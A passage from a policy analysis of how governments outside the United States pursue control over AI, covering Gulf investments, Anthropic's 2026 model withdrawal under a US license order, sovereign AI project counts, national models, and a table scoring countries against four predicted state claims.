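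Neither country took a leading company from private owners, and neither runs a project that could plausibly build the world's most capable model. So although the state owns the investments, they fit Bostrom's forecast poorly. Both governments have an obvious economic motive, since they want industries that will still earn money when oil no longer does.

Gulf funds also own parts of American laboratories. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, invested in OpenAI and xAI in 2024, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in Anthropic in 2025. Several foreign governments already owned shares in these companies when Trump wondered aloud in 2026 whether the US government should. But the funds invested alongside many others, and a small stake in OpenAI doesn't let Abu Dhabi decide what the company builds.

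The United States has some control over the Gulf's data centers. The UAE accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China to get a framework for a five-gigawatt AI campus. Abu Dhabi's government also has a "sovereign" cloud, which CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* lists at $3.54 billion. It runs on more than 4,000 Nvidia chips in a system operated by Oracle, another American company.

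### Countries with no frontier developer

Most governments have no leading AI laboratory to nationalize or regulate. This mattered in June 2026, when the American license order led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide. Businesses and public bodies in allied countries lost access without warning, and their contracts usually gave them no claim against anyone. Some companies had built the models into their daily operations, and their systems stopped mid-task. Anthropic also had to withdraw the models from other companies' clouds, so customers who used Claude that way lost access too.

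A second letter, on June 26, let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos again. Most foreign customers had to wait until July 1 to regain access to Fable. President Macron of France warned that European governments couldn't build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe spent billions on its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. The comparison is good for motives, but it makes building an alternative look easier than it is, because ten-year-old navigation satellites still work, while an AI model that old is nearly useless.

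The cost of the final training run for a frontier model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and Woodward and Rogoyski expect single runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3–5 billion and needs up to 180 megawatts of power. But better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months. A determined government can therefore build something like last year's model, though this won't help much against an attacker who has this year's.

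Many governments are trying anyway. CNAS keeps an index of "sovereign AI" projects, in which a government puts substantial public money into its own computing, models or data for strategic reasons. There was one such project in January 2023. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a post by one of the index's authors, puts the total at 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions soon after the index launched in April 2026. By the middle of the year there were 184 projects in 67 countries, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026).

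These numbers overstate the effort. Forty percent of the countries have only one project, and the UAE and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed investment. The totals also combine money that governments have spent with money they have only announced. More than three-fifths of the projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those have at least one American partner. Nvidia supplies chips to 45% of the infrastructure projects. A government that replaces an American cloud service with a national data center built on American chips has mostly moved its dependence from one American supplier to another.

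The national models are far behind the leading ones. South Korea's A.X K1, from a group of companies and universities led by SK Telecom, is one of the more ambitious. It has 519 billion parameters but uses only 33 billion for each piece of text, and its developers trained it on about 10 trillion pieces. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter for each piece, training took about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a fiftieth of Biden's reporting threshold. The model may still serve Korean offices well. In Switzerland, the canton of Ticino adapted the national model, Apertus, to translate confidential documents, and it translated them better than one of Meta's models.

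Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that small states leave frontier training to others and spend tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars on computers that can run open or licensed models for sensitive work. The advice is sensible but depends on Beijing and American companies continuing to publish good models. In July 2026 Washington was reportedly considering limits on access to Chinese open models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep their own copies of weights they have lawfully obtained, which would still work after a ban but would soon be out of date.

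Governments that can't control the technology alone have the most to gain from common rules, but so far they have mostly obtained promises. On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Neither the United States nor China signed. Two weeks later, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks.

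### The four claims outside the United States

| Government | Security | Closing | Control | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Met | Partly met, and fully met if the October draft takes effect | Met, mainly for censorship | Partly met through 1% stakes with special rights |
| Britain | Partly met | Partly met through its law on takeovers and licenses | Partly met through voluntary testing | Not met |
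| European Union | Not met by the AI Act | Not met | Partly met through binding duties | Not met |
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | Partly met | Not met by rules of their own | No leading developer to control | Not met, since the state-owned projects are not leading ones |
| Most other countries | Partly met at most | Not met | No leading developer to control | Not met |

China fits the prediction best, and in some ways better than the United States. It has restricted the movement of researchers, reversed a foreign takeover and required approval before companies offer models to the public. But most of these measures extend what it already did. It censors newspapers and takes stakes in video apps, so it would probably have supervised chatbots even if nobody had thought AI could become superintelligent. The measures of 2026 are better evidence for the early writers' prediction, because they followed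 the sale of Manus and the arrival of Mythos and concern who has the technology more than what it writes.

Elsewhere, security was often one of several motives. CNAS lists defense, local jobs, national languages and independence from foreign suppliers as reasons for sovereign AI, and says that they often overlap. Its index can't show which reason matters most. The index includes only projects with an explicit link to national strategic interests, so it leaves out governments that treat AI as ordinary business.

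The early texts also contained little about governments that depend on someone else's AI. Four months before Washington issued the license order, a Lawfare article by CNAS researchers (2026) described many countries as hedging against a change in American policy. This was a security concern in a sense, but these countries feared losing access to AI, and the state they wanted protection from was often an ally.
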